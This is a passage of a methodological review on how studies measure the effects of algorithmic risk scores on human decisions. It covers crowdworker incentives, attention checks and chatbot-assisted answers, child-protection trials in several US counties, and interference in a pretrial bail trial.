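*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed how 97 crowdworker studies of AI-assisted decisions paid participants. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, usually for accuracy. Researchers mostly gave no reason for the amounts they chose, and only 12 papers discussed how payment might have affected the results. The few experiments that varied pay had mixed results. In one, rewards changed how often people accepted bad advice, while in another, higher stakes made no difference to trust. The tasks differed too much to show which result is typical.

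The formula matters as well as the amount. Suppose a worker believes that a defendant has a 30% chance of rearrest. Under the squared formula that Green and Chen used, her best answer is 30%. Now suppose the researcher pays according to plain distance instead:

reward = 1 − |prediction − outcome|

If a participant believes the risk is 30%, answering 30% earns her 0.7 with a probability of 70% and 0.3 with a probability of 30%, or 0.58 on average. Answering 0% earns her 0.70 on average. The formula therefore pays her more to hide what she believes, and a researcher who took 0% as her real estimate would conclude that she had badly underestimated the risk.

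Even a sound payment formula may involve too little money to affect how workers answer. Fogliato and colleagues paid up to 20 cents per case and used the squared formula for about half of the cases. In those cases, an estimate that is off by 20 points costs the worker 0.2² × 20 cents, or 0.8 cents, on average. Their workers earned $12.70 an hour, or 0.8 cents every 2.3 seconds. If a worker had other work at the same rate, she would lose money by spending five more seconds to correct a 20-point mistake.

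The workers behaved much as this sum suggests. They spent a median of 10 seconds on each case, or about 12 excluding the two-step answers, while a bail hearing in Dane County took at least three minutes. Workers also took long breaks, so total survey time is a poor measure of the attention they gave to any one case. Earlier studies of reoffending reported only that total, from which Fogliato and colleagues estimate that workers in those studies also averaged less than 15 seconds per case.

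Quick answers did not obviously distort the results. Fogliato and colleagues' findings on anchoring were the same after they dropped every answer given in under 10 seconds, and workers spent hardly any longer on the cases they got right than on those they got wrong. But if extra effort barely improves accuracy, a bonus for accuracy gives workers little reason to try harder.

### When an answer counts as a mistake

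Many of these studies conclude that people rely on advice too much or too little. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can draw this conclusion only if participants had enough information to work out the best answer in principle. Participants need to know their options, the possible outcomes and how the researcher will score them. They also need enough information to work out how likely each outcome is, given what is on the screen. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 claimed to find flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 met this standard in at least one condition.

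In a hypothetical study, a worker learns that a model is right about 80% of the people who are later rearrested and 80% of those who are not. She must decide whether to agree with its prediction that a particular defendant will be rearrested. If 50 in 100 defendants are rearrested, the model flags 40 of them and 10 of the other 50, so a flagged defendant has an 80% chance of rearrest and she should agree. If only 10 in 100 are rearrested, it flags 8 of them and 18 of the other 90, so the chance is 8 in 26, or 31%, and she should disagree. Unless the researcher tells her how common rearrest is, she can't know which case applies, and it would be unfair to call her agreement over-reliance.

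Hullman and colleagues also insist that an answer be judged by what the person could have known. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast was bad has not made a mistake if it stays dry. Studies break this rule when they define over-reliance as agreeing with a model that turns out to be wrong. If a well-tested model puts the risk at 80%, agreeing with it is sensible, even though these studies would count that as over-reliance one time in five.

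Fogliato and colleagues come fairly close to the standard. They told workers that 42% of the offenders were rearrested, that the model's percentages were reliable, and that it knew everything the workers knew and more. A worker's best estimate was therefore the model's own, and her best yes-or-no answer was yes whenever that estimate was above 50%. Because the study collected both the estimate and the yes-or-no answer, it could also show where some of the errors arose. A worker who wrote 40% and then said yes either made a mistake in turning her belief into a choice or misunderstood the percentage scale.

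In Green and Chen's third experiment, workers made yes-or-no bail decisions that had no best answer, because they had to decide for themselves how much to value a defendant's liberty. The experiment can show that the score changed how workers weighed risk, but not that the change was a mistake.

If researchers try to meet Lurie and Mulligan's objection by making vignettes more like real bail decisions, the answers will depend more on values, and the researchers will have less justification for calling any of them wrong. They could set a penalty for each kind of error and pay participants accordingly, but they would then be testing whether participants can apply the researchers' values.

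### Careless answers and machine-written ones

All this assumes that the workers read the cases. Mechanical Turk lets researchers screen workers by their record on the platform, and Fogliato and colleagues admitted only those with at least 500 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. In three of the descriptions, they also hid a sentence that gave away the answer, and they removed anyone who still answered wrong. Of the 1,438 workers who started, about 900 failed one of these checks. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, which used two checks, 29% failed.

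Removing workers who fail attention checks helps, but some careless ones still pass. A worker who clicks at random has a one in eight chance of passing three yes-or-no checks. If everyone who failed had been clicking at random, there would have been about 1,030 such workers, and the 130 or so who passed would make up about a quarter of the final sample of 531. The true number is probably lower, because attentive people sometimes miss a sentence and fail a check too.

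Dropping people also puts random assignment at risk. Two of the three checks came after workers had started their assigned version of the task. If the longer version, with two sets of answers per case, drove away more of the impatient workers, the remaining groups would no longer be alike. The groups ended up nearly equal in size, 260 and 271, which is reassuring but doesn't prove they were equally patient. Because of a technical fault, one batch of 188 workers also saw the cases the model got right before those it got wrong. The researchers found little sign that this affected reliance.

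Random clicking usually makes an effect look smaller. If a score moves attentive workers by 10 points and 30% of the sample clicks at random, the average movement is 7 points. The researcher needs at least twice as many people to detect the effect, but is unlikely to find one that isn't there. Random answers can also make people look worse at the task, because someone who clicks at random is right half of the time, even when nine in ten defendants stay out of trouble. But carelessness can't be the main reason Lin and colleagues' workers did so badly on violent crime. Random clicking alone would have had to account for about 70% of the answers to lower accuracy from 83% to 60%, and all of the workers had passed two checks.

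Answers from a language model are more dangerous, because they are not random. Suppose a score has no effect on people, but one worker in five pastes each case into a chatbot, and the chatbot moves its estimate 15 points towards any score in the text. Workers who were shown the score will be 3 points closer to it on average than workers who were not, so the researcher will report an influence on human judgement that does not exist. Chatbot answers can also hide part of a real effect, for example if people rely on a score more for black defendants but the chatbot treats all defendants alike.

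A larger sample reduces random noise but not the bias that arises when workers consult the same chatbot, so it may make the researcher more confident in a wrong answer. The usual statistics treat 200 such workers as 200 separate people, but their answers are closer to those of one participant questioned 200 times.

The standard safeguards can raise the share of workers in the sample who use a language model. A model processes all of the text it is given, so it will normally pass an attention check hidden there. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 workers use a model and all pass the checks, while only 37% of the rest do, the share of workers who ended up in Fogliato and colleagues' sample. The final sample then has 100 machine-assisted workers and 333 others, so the machine-assisted share has risen from 10% to 23%. Approval records don't help much, since a worker who hands in fluent, accurate answers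 will have a good one. Time limits catch people who click too fast, but a program that fills in the survey by itself can wait. A bonus for accuracy, the usual remedy for carelessness, gives workers a reason to get help.

Dressel and Farid, Lin and colleagues, and Fogliato and colleagues collected answers before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so their failure rates are evidence about careless clicking but don't indicate how many workers use a language model now. Later work is more exposed to language model use, since most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review appeared between 2023 and 2025, and 20 of the 22 relied on novices. Researchers can record whether a worker pastes text or leaves the survey window, which would catch someone copying cases into a chatbot in another tab, but not someone who photographs the screen with a phone.

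Researchers can also bring participants into a supervised room, but they then lose much of the speed and low price that made crowdworkers attractive. Chatbot use is less of a problem in a field trial. If a judge consults a chatbot before ruling, that is part of how the court decides cases, and the trial still measures how the score affects the court's actual decisions.

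## Whether a result from one institution holds in another

Child protection is a good field in which to examine whether an agency would get the same result as a successful field trial elsewhere, because several counties have used very similar tools. Researchers have studied risk scores in Allegheny County and at least four other American counties, and the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology worked on the tools in at least three of the others. The results have differed between counties.

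### A trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties and covered 4,681 children. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers review the new hotline reports and decide which families an investigator should visit. About 170 workers sat on these teams during the trial. They sent an investigator in about 30% of cases, and many of the other families never learned that anyone had reported them.

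The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 means 14%, and a score of 20 means 48%. The tool relies mainly on the family's earlier contact with the agency and uses no information about the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly everything it uses, so it mostly saves them from searching a long file and combining the information themselves.

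After someone read the allegation aloud, one worker, usually the supervisor, typed in the case number. The screen showed scores only for households chosen at random. The team then talked until everyone agreed. Teams didn't have to use the tool, but they wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

Grimon and Mills randomised households, so each family stayed in the same group if it was reported again. This kept the two groups separate even though children averaged 2.2 reports each during the trial.

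The developer's team accidentally overwrote some of the random assignments, so the analysis leaves out 238 children whose group is unknown. Another 80 children in the control group later got scores because their families had changed. Grimon and Mills checked how much these switches could affect the results, and the results held up.

### Fewer hospital visits

Agency records are a poor guide to whether children are safer, because much abuse goes unreported. Grimon and Mills therefore matched the children to statewide hospital records and counted six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment. They began counting 30 days after the report, since an investigation may itself lead to a doctor's visit.

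| Kind of visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six outcomes fell, but none of the falls is individually significant at the 5% level. An index combining them was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not a way of combining them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results. The weakest result was for a count of separate visits of any of the six kinds, which fell by 13% (p = 0.10).

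An earlier version of *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reported a 29% fall in injury admissions. The change to 21% probably reflects the choice of sample. The 2026 version uses all 4,681 children for its main results and gives the index separately for the 3,431 reported in the trial's first year. Looking at this smaller group is sensible because children who entered the trial near the end had little time to turn up in a hospital, which pushes the estimated effect towards zero. Among the first-year children, the index fell by 0.062 standard deviations (p = 0.032), and several of the six reductions became significant. But Grimon and Mills had not registered this restriction in advance, and choosing a sample after seeing the data may exaggerate the effect, so 21% is the safer figure to quote.

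Much of the benefit seems to come from a small drop in the number of badly harmed children. Without the score, 1.5% of children (roughly 35) were in the worst 1% of the whole sample on the index, compared with about 0.6% (roughly 15) with it. The children in that worst 1% had index values from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean. If they averaged 6, having 20 fewer of them would account for the entire fall in the index. The difference between the two groups' shares has a low p-value (0.004), but Grimon and Mills didn't plan this comparison in advance either. An effect that depends so heavily on 20 children could be quite different in a second trial, even in the same county.

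### The same number of investigations, for different children

The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans, lists the rate of investigation as a primary outcome. That rate didn't change, and workers didn't investigate high-scoring children more often either. In both groups, a child's score was almost unrelated to the chance of an investigation.

The decision depends heavily on the new allegation, which the tool has no data on, so this is less odd than it looks for a score that predicts harm. State law requires an investigation when someone clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the family has no record. The agency should not investigate a report that doesn't describe abuse or neglect, however long the child's record is. Within the previous year, the agency had also investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added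 little.

In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills reported that the tool made workers slightly less inclined to investigate children with high scores. That pattern disappeared when they left out 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody looked at the tool.

Teams with the score chose different children to investigate. Among the children they decided not to investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower than among those turned down without the score (p about 0.07). The groups were alike before the decisions, so teams with the score seem to have missed fewer children in danger. Investigators also recorded injuries for about 11% of the children they investigated when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they did not.

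The teams left about 70% of children uninvestigated, so the improvement of 0.06 among them accounts for 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042 of the overall fall of 0.05. If riskier children had moved into the investigated group and the visits had done nothing for them, harm in that group would have risen enough to cancel out this improvement. Harm did not rise that much, which suggests that the visits protected children.

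Grimon and Mills think the score freed workers to concentrate on the current allegation. With the score, the teams' notes mentioned siblings or custody 4.1 percentage points more often, up from 59%, and used words about timing, such as "new" and "prior", 4.3 points more often, up from 65%. These small shifts don't show that the particular number mattered. Seeing any score at all may have reminded workers to think about the family's history. In that case, a county with a more accurate tool couldn't expect a larger benefit.

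The researchers also considered whether the county should require investigations at the top of the scale. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams did not have the score and only 0.1 above when they did, so workers with the score were already finding most of the children such a rule would catch.

### A different route in Northampton County

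Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a risk score on 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. The score went to supervisors, who choose which cases need closer scrutiny. When they had it alongside the usual records, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the score did not appear to widen racial disparities.

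Both trials found benefits, but the Northampton result does not confirm the Colorado one, because the agencies responded to the tool differently. The Colorado agency investigated no more than before and gave children with high scores no extra attention, while Northampton did more for those children in particular. A third county budgeting from the Colorado result would set aside little beyond the cost of the tool, but if it relied on the Northampton result, it would also plan for more foster homes.

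The contrast between Colorado and Northampton is clearer for investigations than for foster care, because the Colorado trial had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15% change in removals from home. A modest rise like Northampton's could have gone undetected there.

The two trials also measured success differently. Later reports fell in Northampton, but they fell by only 5% in Colorado, which could easily be due to chance. Grimon and Mills regard reports as a noisy measure because they depend on who is watching the child. In their data, repeat reports from the police fell by 12.5% and those from schools rose by 7.6%, but neither change was significant.

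A child who moves into foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the report, so the extra placements may directly cause some of the fall in later reports. That fall could reflect a gain in safety, but it doesn't show that children are better off overall. Hospital records like those in Colorado would help show whether they are, but only in part, since removal can harm a child in ways that never lead to a hospital visit.

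According to *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports*, a LehighValleyNews.com story, the county's tool predicts whether a child will be in out-of-home care within a year. If high scores lead supervisors to place more children, the predictions will come true more often, and the tool will look more accurate after the county adopts it even if it has not improved.

The same story describes one way supervisors used the tool, though perhaps not the way the randomised trial tested. Front-line staff never saw the score. When a screener decided against an investigation, a supervisor ran the case through the tool and didn't have to read the file if the score was 8 or lower. In Colorado, by contrast, the score was part of a discussion among about five people. Two counties could therefore use the same software and still be testing different interventions.

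### The same developer, and teams that kept their minds made up

The Valley Ledger's *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool* reports that Northampton commissioned its tool from the centre that had worked in Colorado. The centre had also built a tool for Douglas County, a second Colorado county. According to the centre's *Douglas County Decision Aid*, the county's leaders introduced it in a year-long randomised trial that began in February 2019.

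As part of that trial, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 41 team meetings covering 207 reports. Only some of the teams had the score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but didn't find those in the middle useful. One worker said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score matched their view, they took it as confirmation and moved on. When it didn't, they usually explained the difference away by saying that the tool put too much weight on the past or didn't account for help the family was already getting. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision.

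Douglas County looks very similar on paper to the county that Grimon and Mills studied. Both were in Colorado and had teams of social workers using a tool from the same developer, which gave a score from 1 to 20 based on a prediction of foster care. The most important difference may be when the teams looked at the score. In Grimon and Mills's county, they opened the tool after hearing the allegation and before deliberating. In Douglas County, they had instructions to discuss the case and reach an assessment before looking at the score, so a score that disagreed challenged a decision they had already made.

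This conflicts with what Fogliato and colleagues found with crowdworkers, who moved further towards a score when they had answered first. But a crowdworker can revise a number in private, while a team has to reopen an argument it has just settled. Neither county varied the order at random, so the explanation remains a guess. A county could easily test it by telling half of its teams to open the score before the discussion and half to open it afterwards.

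The transcripts are also weaker evidence of no effect than they seem. Eiermann and colleagues tested whether children with higher scores were more likely to be investigated and found no association (p = 0.72). Grimon and Mills found almost no association in their county, yet harm fell there. A score can change which children a team chooses to investigate without making it choose more high scorers. The Douglas test was also imprecise. Within its margin of error, the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from less than a sixth of the odds at a score of 1 to about three times those odds.

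Counting the decisions that teams reversed after opening the score has a similar limit, since it would miss a team that looked at the score early and asked a better question because of it, but had not yet made a decision to reverse.

The difference in how the score affected unsure workers is harder to explain away. In Grimon and Mills's county, nearly all of the benefit came in cases where the notes showed that workers were unsure, about half of all cases. The Douglas teams were often unsure too, but a middling score did not resolve their uncertainty. If the score in the first county worked by redirecting workers' attention to the allegation, it could have helped even when it was uninformative. The Douglas teams, however, saw their score after they had finished discussing the allegation.

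The wider Douglas trial can't settle whether a result from one institution holds in another. According to Grimon and Mills, it found slightly shorter discussions and some change in the rate of investigation, but had too little statistical power to detect effects on children. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, which assigned the tool to teams by the day, so a family could have a score at one report and none at the next.

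### An effect that faded

A fourth county did not plan an experiment at all. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States whose computer system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They compared how decisions changed in the two kinds of meeting, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. (Vaithianathan led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's county.)

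With the score available, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and assigned more of the remaining cases to a less intrusive track. Decisions about higher-risk reports didn't change. The effects were small and weakened after the early months.

A result may not hold even in the same institution a year later. A county that adopts a tool expects to use it for years, and the first months of use may be unusually good. In Grimon and Mills's trial, harm fell by similar amounts in each of the first three quarters of the sample. They found no effect for the last quarter, but those children had the least time in which to end up in hospital, so this is weak evidence on whether the benefit was wearing off.

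The four sites compare as follows:

| | Grimon and Mills's county | Northampton | Douglas | Western county |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Teams of about five | Supervisors | Teams | A supervisor and up to three caseworkers |
| Who gets more intervention | Different children, same total | Those at highest risk | Hardly any change in the transcripts | Nobody; fewer low-risk children investigated |
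| What happens to children | Fewer hospital visits | Fewer later reports | Trial too weak to tell | No clear evidence |

### Whether the decision can change the outcome

A score can improve an outcome only if it changes a decision and the new decision affects the outcome. The second condition was mostly unmet in Dane County, where bail seldom seemed to change how people behaved. Decisions in child protection have more scope to improve outcomes, because an investigator may find an injury, arrange treatment or remove a child from danger.

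When the total number of investigations stays the same, as in Grimon and Mills's county, the benefit is roughly

benefit = number of swaps × (benefit of visiting the children added − benefit of visiting the children dropped)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that for every 100 reports the score leads a team to investigate 5 children it would otherwise have passed over and to drop 5 it would have investigated. Visits prevent a hospital stay for 20% of the added children and would have done so for 4% of the dropped ones. The swaps then prevent 5 × (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.8 hospital stays per 100 reports. If investigators in another county have so many cases that a visit helps only half as often, the same swaps prevent 0.4. If that county's teams decide before looking at the score, it doesn't change which children they visit and so prevents no hospital stays.

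In Northampton, as far as the results show, the agency added interventions without taking them from anyone else, so no loss to others offsets the benefit, but the cost is higher. Before buying anything, a county can separately check how often its visits lead to help for a family and whether its teams discuss the score or only read it out. It may already know the first, and a few weeks of observing meetings would show the second.

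The rate of investigation matters in the same way. The county that Grimon and Mills studied investigated 30% of reports, compared with about 50% nationally. An agency that investigates half of its reports misses fewer children in danger, so there are fewer missed cases for a score to help find. It also makes more unnecessary visits, so the main benefit of a score there might be sparing families an investigation, and that benefit would hardly show up in hospital records.

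Grimon and Mills offer a more formal account of when their result should carry over. Workers form an impression of each child's risk, which is partly wrong, and then combine it with what they know about the average child. If they do this in the best possible way, the typical size of their mistakes, measured as a variance, is

variance of mistakes = (R × N) ÷ (R + N)

R is how much true risk varies between children, and N is the amount of error in the workers' impressions. In the model, children come to harm when workers underestimate their risk, and the score helps by reducing N.

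If R and N are both 100, the variance of mistakes is 50. A score that halves N lowers the variance to about 33, a fall of 17. In an agency whose workers already judge accurately, N might be 10, and halving it lowers the variance from 9.1 to 4.8, a fall of only 4.3. The tool has the same proportional effect on workers' judgement in both agencies, but it does about a quarter as much good in the second.

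This is the kind of model needed if Falk and Heckman are right, and it usefully predicts that a score should help most where cases vary widely and workers have poor information. But it assumes that the score reduces error, and the counties seem to differ in whether it does. The model has no term for a team that has stopped heeding the score. It also assumes that a correct estimate leads to effective help.

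Grimon and Mills think two features of their county may have been important. Workers knew they had information that the tool lacked, and they decided in groups. Both were also true in Douglas County, where workers used that information mainly as a reason to dismiss the score. In Grimon and Mills's trial, larger teams seemed to benefit slightly more from the tool, but the differences in harm were too uncertain to confirm this.

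### One county is a sample of one

Grimon and Mills say they are cautiously optimistic about external validity, partly because their sample is fairly representative of the children reported in that county. That supports applying the result to other children there. But the trial took place in one agency, so however many children it includes, it provides only one observation for predicting what would happen in another agency.

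A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The fall in injury admissions was 21%, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2%. That margin covers only the luck of which children in this county got the score. Suppose that the true effect also varies from county to county, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. This number is invented, because nobody has measured it. The uncertainty about a new county then combines the trial's own standard error, about 11 points, with the variation in both counties:

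√(11² + 10² + 10²) ≈ 18 points

The plausible range for the new county extends about twice that in each direction, from a fall of 57% to a rise of 15%. Repeating the trial with a million children in the same county would remove the 11 but leave the two 10s, so the range would still run from a fall of 49% to a rise of 7%. Only trials in more counties that measure the same outcome can show how large the variation is. So far the outcome measured is hospital visits in one county and later reports in another, so nobody can put the results on a common scale.

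The Colorado result on racial disparities is probably less likely to hold elsewhere than some of the trial's other results. When workers didn't have the score, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to get an investigation than other children with similar scores. When workers had it, the gap nearly closed. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The county's population is also 92% white. An agency in a large city can't assume that its workers start with the same gap or that a score would close it. Northampton's finding that disparities didn't widen is weaker and doesn't confirm that a score narrows them.

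### Which institutions agree to a trial

More trials would help less than expected if the institutions that run them are unusual. Researchers can randomise cases only where the leadership allows it, and the places that agree tend to have good data, spare staff time and managers who like the idea. If those places would also benefit more from the tool than others would, the average result from all the trials will be too favourable, a problem known as site selection bias.

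Imagine 100 counties. In 20 well-run ones a score would cut injuries by 20%, and half of these would host a trial. In the other 80 it would cut them by 5%, and only one in 20 would host. That gives 10 trials in well-run counties and 4 elsewhere, with an average effect of

(10 × 20% + 4 × 5%) ÷ 14 ≈ 16%

The true average over all 100 counties is (20 × 20% + 80 × 5%) ÷ 100 = 8%. Even if all 14 trials were perfectly randomised and correct about their own counties, together they would overstate the average benefit by a factor of two. A legislator who saw the same result 14 times would have good reason to trust it, but would be wrong about the counties as a whole.

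The Colorado county had several features of a promising site: an extensive data system, household incomes about 15% above the national average, and managers who encouraged staff to use the tool. Some states have avoided such tools because they fear bias, so no trial has taken place where distrust is strongest. Reweighting can correct for differences in income or caseload if the trials include enough variety, but it can't correct for differences in willingness when no unwilling county has taken part.

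The bias can also go the other way. A well-run agency may already catch most of the children in danger, so a score can add little, as in the example with clear-sighted workers. A struggling agency might gain more, if its staff had time to consult the score. Which tendency is stronger is an open question, and data from the four counties here can't settle it, because all of them chose to have a tool.

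Support from an agency's leaders doesn't guarantee that staff will be willing to use a tool, since the manager who signs the agreement with the researchers may never attend the meetings where the score is meant to affect decisions. Douglas County's leaders set up a randomised trial and required training, but some workers admitted that they hadn't read the materials, and several didn't know what the scores meant. Eiermann and colleagues found that workers considered the score unhelpful, but saw no principled resistance to it.

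Researchers can reduce the problem by recording which institutions they approached and which refused, then comparing the two groups on measures such as caseload and staff turnover. A state that intends to introduce a score everywhere can do better by choosing at random which counties start first, so that the comparison includes reluctant counties as well as keen ones. The fault in the western county's computer system also allowed a comparison, on a small scale, without anyone having to volunteer for an experiment, although the county had chosen to buy the tool. The effect found there was small and short-lived.

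## What field trials leave unmeasured

A field trial measures the effect of access to an aid, however many institutions take part. That effect only partly shows how people used the aid, because very different behaviour can produce the same effect.

### Changes that cancel out

It is tempting to conclude from the rise in agreement with the PSA in Dane County, from 69.9% to 75.5%, that the score changed 5.6% of decisions, but some decisions may have moved towards the recommendation while others moved away. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call a decision "yielding" if it would match the recommendation only with the score on view, and "contrarian" if it would match only with the score hidden. A trial measures the yielding share minus the contrarian share. Both columns of this table fit the Dane County figures:

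| Kind of decision | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the recommendation either way | 69.9% | 45.4% |
| Yielding | 5.6% | 30.1% |
| Contrarian | 0% | 24.5% |
| Goes against the recommendation either way | 24.5% | 0% |

The score changed 5.6% of decisions in one column and 54.6% in the other. The higher figure is implausible, but a few contrarian decisions, which move away from the score's advice, are likely in a courtroom where a defence lawyer can argue that a high score rests on one old conviction. If 3% of decisions were contrarian, 8.6% must have been yielding, or moved towards the advice, so the score changed 11.6% of decisions in total. A crowdworker study can count the switches in each direction if it records people's answers before they see the score.

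### Offering an aid and consulting it

Access also differs from use. In the Colorado trial, where teams noted down the score in at least 73% of the cases that had one, the fall of 0.05 standard deviations in harm that Grimon and Mills report is the effect of offering the score. To get the effect of consulting it, they scale that up:

effect of consulting = effect of access ÷ share of cases in which teams consulted the score

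Dividing 0.05 by 0.73 gives about 0.07. This assumes that access made no difference in meetings where nobody looked, and that 73% is the true rate of use, although some note-takers probably forgot to write the number down. If teams looked in 90% of cases, the effect of consulting was under 0.06.

Grimon and Mills regard the effect of access as the one that matters for policy, because a county that buys a voluntary tool can offer it but can't make people consult it. Someone redesigning the screen would care more about the effect of consulting it. Neither effect measures reliance, because a team can read a score aloud, write it down and still dismiss it, as teams in Douglas County often did. In Dane County it is hard to tell even how often commissioners consulted the PSA, because there is no record of who read the printout.

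The share of people who use an aid may also change while the aid stays the same. Esthappan found that judges weigh risk scores in light of bureaucratic, legal and political pressures. A growing backlog or an approaching election could therefore change how many judges use a score, and so change the effect of giving them access to it.

### A score that the lawyers have read too

The prosecutor and the public defender in Dane County had copies of the printout, so the trial's result includes the effects of how they used it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the commissioner never looks at the score, but the prosecutor does and asks for cash bail in 10 more of every 100 high-score cases than he otherwise would. If the commissioner grants half of these extra requests, cash bail rises by 5 points in high-score cases. That increase would correctly count as an effect of the PSA, but it wouldn't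 be evidence that judges rely on scores.

To separate the two routes, a court would need four groups of cases, in which the score goes to everybody, only the judge, only the lawyers, or nobody. At 1,000 cases per group, that doubles the trial from 2,000 cases to 4,000. The judge-only group would also be hard to justify, because the judge could hold someone partly because of a document that the defence had no chance to challenge. A lawyers-only group avoids that problem and would show how much of the effect comes through the lawyers' arguments.

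Lawyers can also use their own estimate of the score in cases that have no printout. Imai and colleagues note that the PSA uses only nine factors and that its construction is public. A prosecutor who has read a few hundred printouts could make a good guess at the score in an odd-numbered case and argue from it.

### How one case's score affects another case

Interference occurs when the treatment of one case affects the decision in another. Judges can cause it. For example, a judge might see a high score on Monday for a 20-year-old with a short record and realise that the formula counts youth heavily. On Tuesday a similar defendant appears without a printout. The judge now thinks him riskier than she would have a week earlier, and sets cash bail. His case belongs to the comparison group, which is meant to show how she decides without the score, but Monday's score has influenced her decision.

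Suppose a judge would agree with the recommendations in 70% of cases if the court had never adopted the score, and in 76% if she saw it every time. If what she learns from the scored cases raises her agreement in the unscored cases to 73%, the measured effect will be 3 points instead of 6. Comparing cases could have the opposite result. After a defendant with the highest score, an unscored defendant with a long record may seem mild, and she may release someone she would normally have held. If this lowers her agreement in the unscored cases to 68%, the measured effect will be 8 points.

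Having a score in only some cases may also change how a judge treats the scores she does see. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* models a judge who wants to decide all her cases in the same way, and so pays little attention to a score that is often missing. When she disagrees with a recommendation,

chance that she follows it = b + a × share of her past cases that had a score

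A trial that provides risk scores in a random half of a judge's cases can understate the effect of full adoption, because she may follow scores more often as she sees more of them. Suppose her chance of following a score starts at 20% and rises in proportion to the share of her cases that have scores, reaching 60% when all of them do. Suppose also that following every recommendation would raise detention by 10 percentage points. With scores in half of her cases, she follows 40% of them, and detention rises by 4 points in those cases. With scores in every case, she follows 60%, and detention rises by 6 points. The trial would therefore understate the effect of full adoption by a third.

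In another version of the model, the judge can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings and follows fewer of them as they become more frequent. The same trial then overstates the effect of full adoption. In simulations with the Dane County data and two or three artificial judges, changing how the scored cases were distributed altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but barely changed it for white men. The data include only 154 non-white women, and the model determined how the judges behaved. The simulations show how large the bias could be if real judges behaved this way, but nobody has established that they do.

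The model also assumes that the judge decides unscored cases exactly as she always did, so it leaves out what she learned on Monday. Wang and Baiocchi allow for that kind of learning by asking what a person would do with and without the aid after different amounts of earlier use. With invented numbers for the share of correct decisions:

| | Never had the aid before | Always had the aid before |
|---|---|---|
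| Aid shown now | 76% | 73% |
| Aid hidden now | 70% | 66% |

Adopting this aid permanently raises accuracy from 70% to 73%. Accuracy rises by 6 points at first, but people lose 3 of them as they grow careless or tired of the advice. They also lose skill, so without the aid they now do 4 points worse than people who never had it. A trial that shows the aid in half of each person's cases can't separate these effects. If half the exposure does half the damage, accuracy in the trial will be 74.5% with the aid and 68% without it. The measured gain will be 6.5 points, more than double the true benefit of adoption, and 2 of those points will come from people's loss of skill in the unaided cases.

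### Looking for interference in Dane County and Colorado

Imai and colleagues guarded against interference in Dane County by using only each person's first arrest. This stops a commissioner from remembering a defendant's earlier score, but he can still apply what he learned from other people's scores.

The researchers checked whether decisions on each of the 274 hearing dates depended on the share of cases with a printout on the previous date. They found no sign of this (p = 0.71), but warn that the test could probably detect only a large effect. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if moving from a day when no case had a printout to a day when every case did multiplied the odds of a harsher decision the next day by 2.7. That is roughly enough to raise the rate of cash bail from 25% to 48%.

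*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* raises the more basic objection that the test reshuffles which cases had the score but keeps the share of cases with it at about half. A commissioner who decided in the first few weeks how seriously to take a score that appears half the time would behave the same way on every later date, so comparing dates could not reveal the effect.

In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills kept each family in the same group throughout. If they had randomized again at every report, a family reported three times would have had a 7 in 8 chance of getting a score at least once. But the same workers decided cases in both groups. Workers who learned from cases with scores to think harder about a family's history could do the same in cases without them. The comparison group would then have benefited too, and the tool's true effect would be larger than the measured one.

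### Randomising judges, weeks or courts

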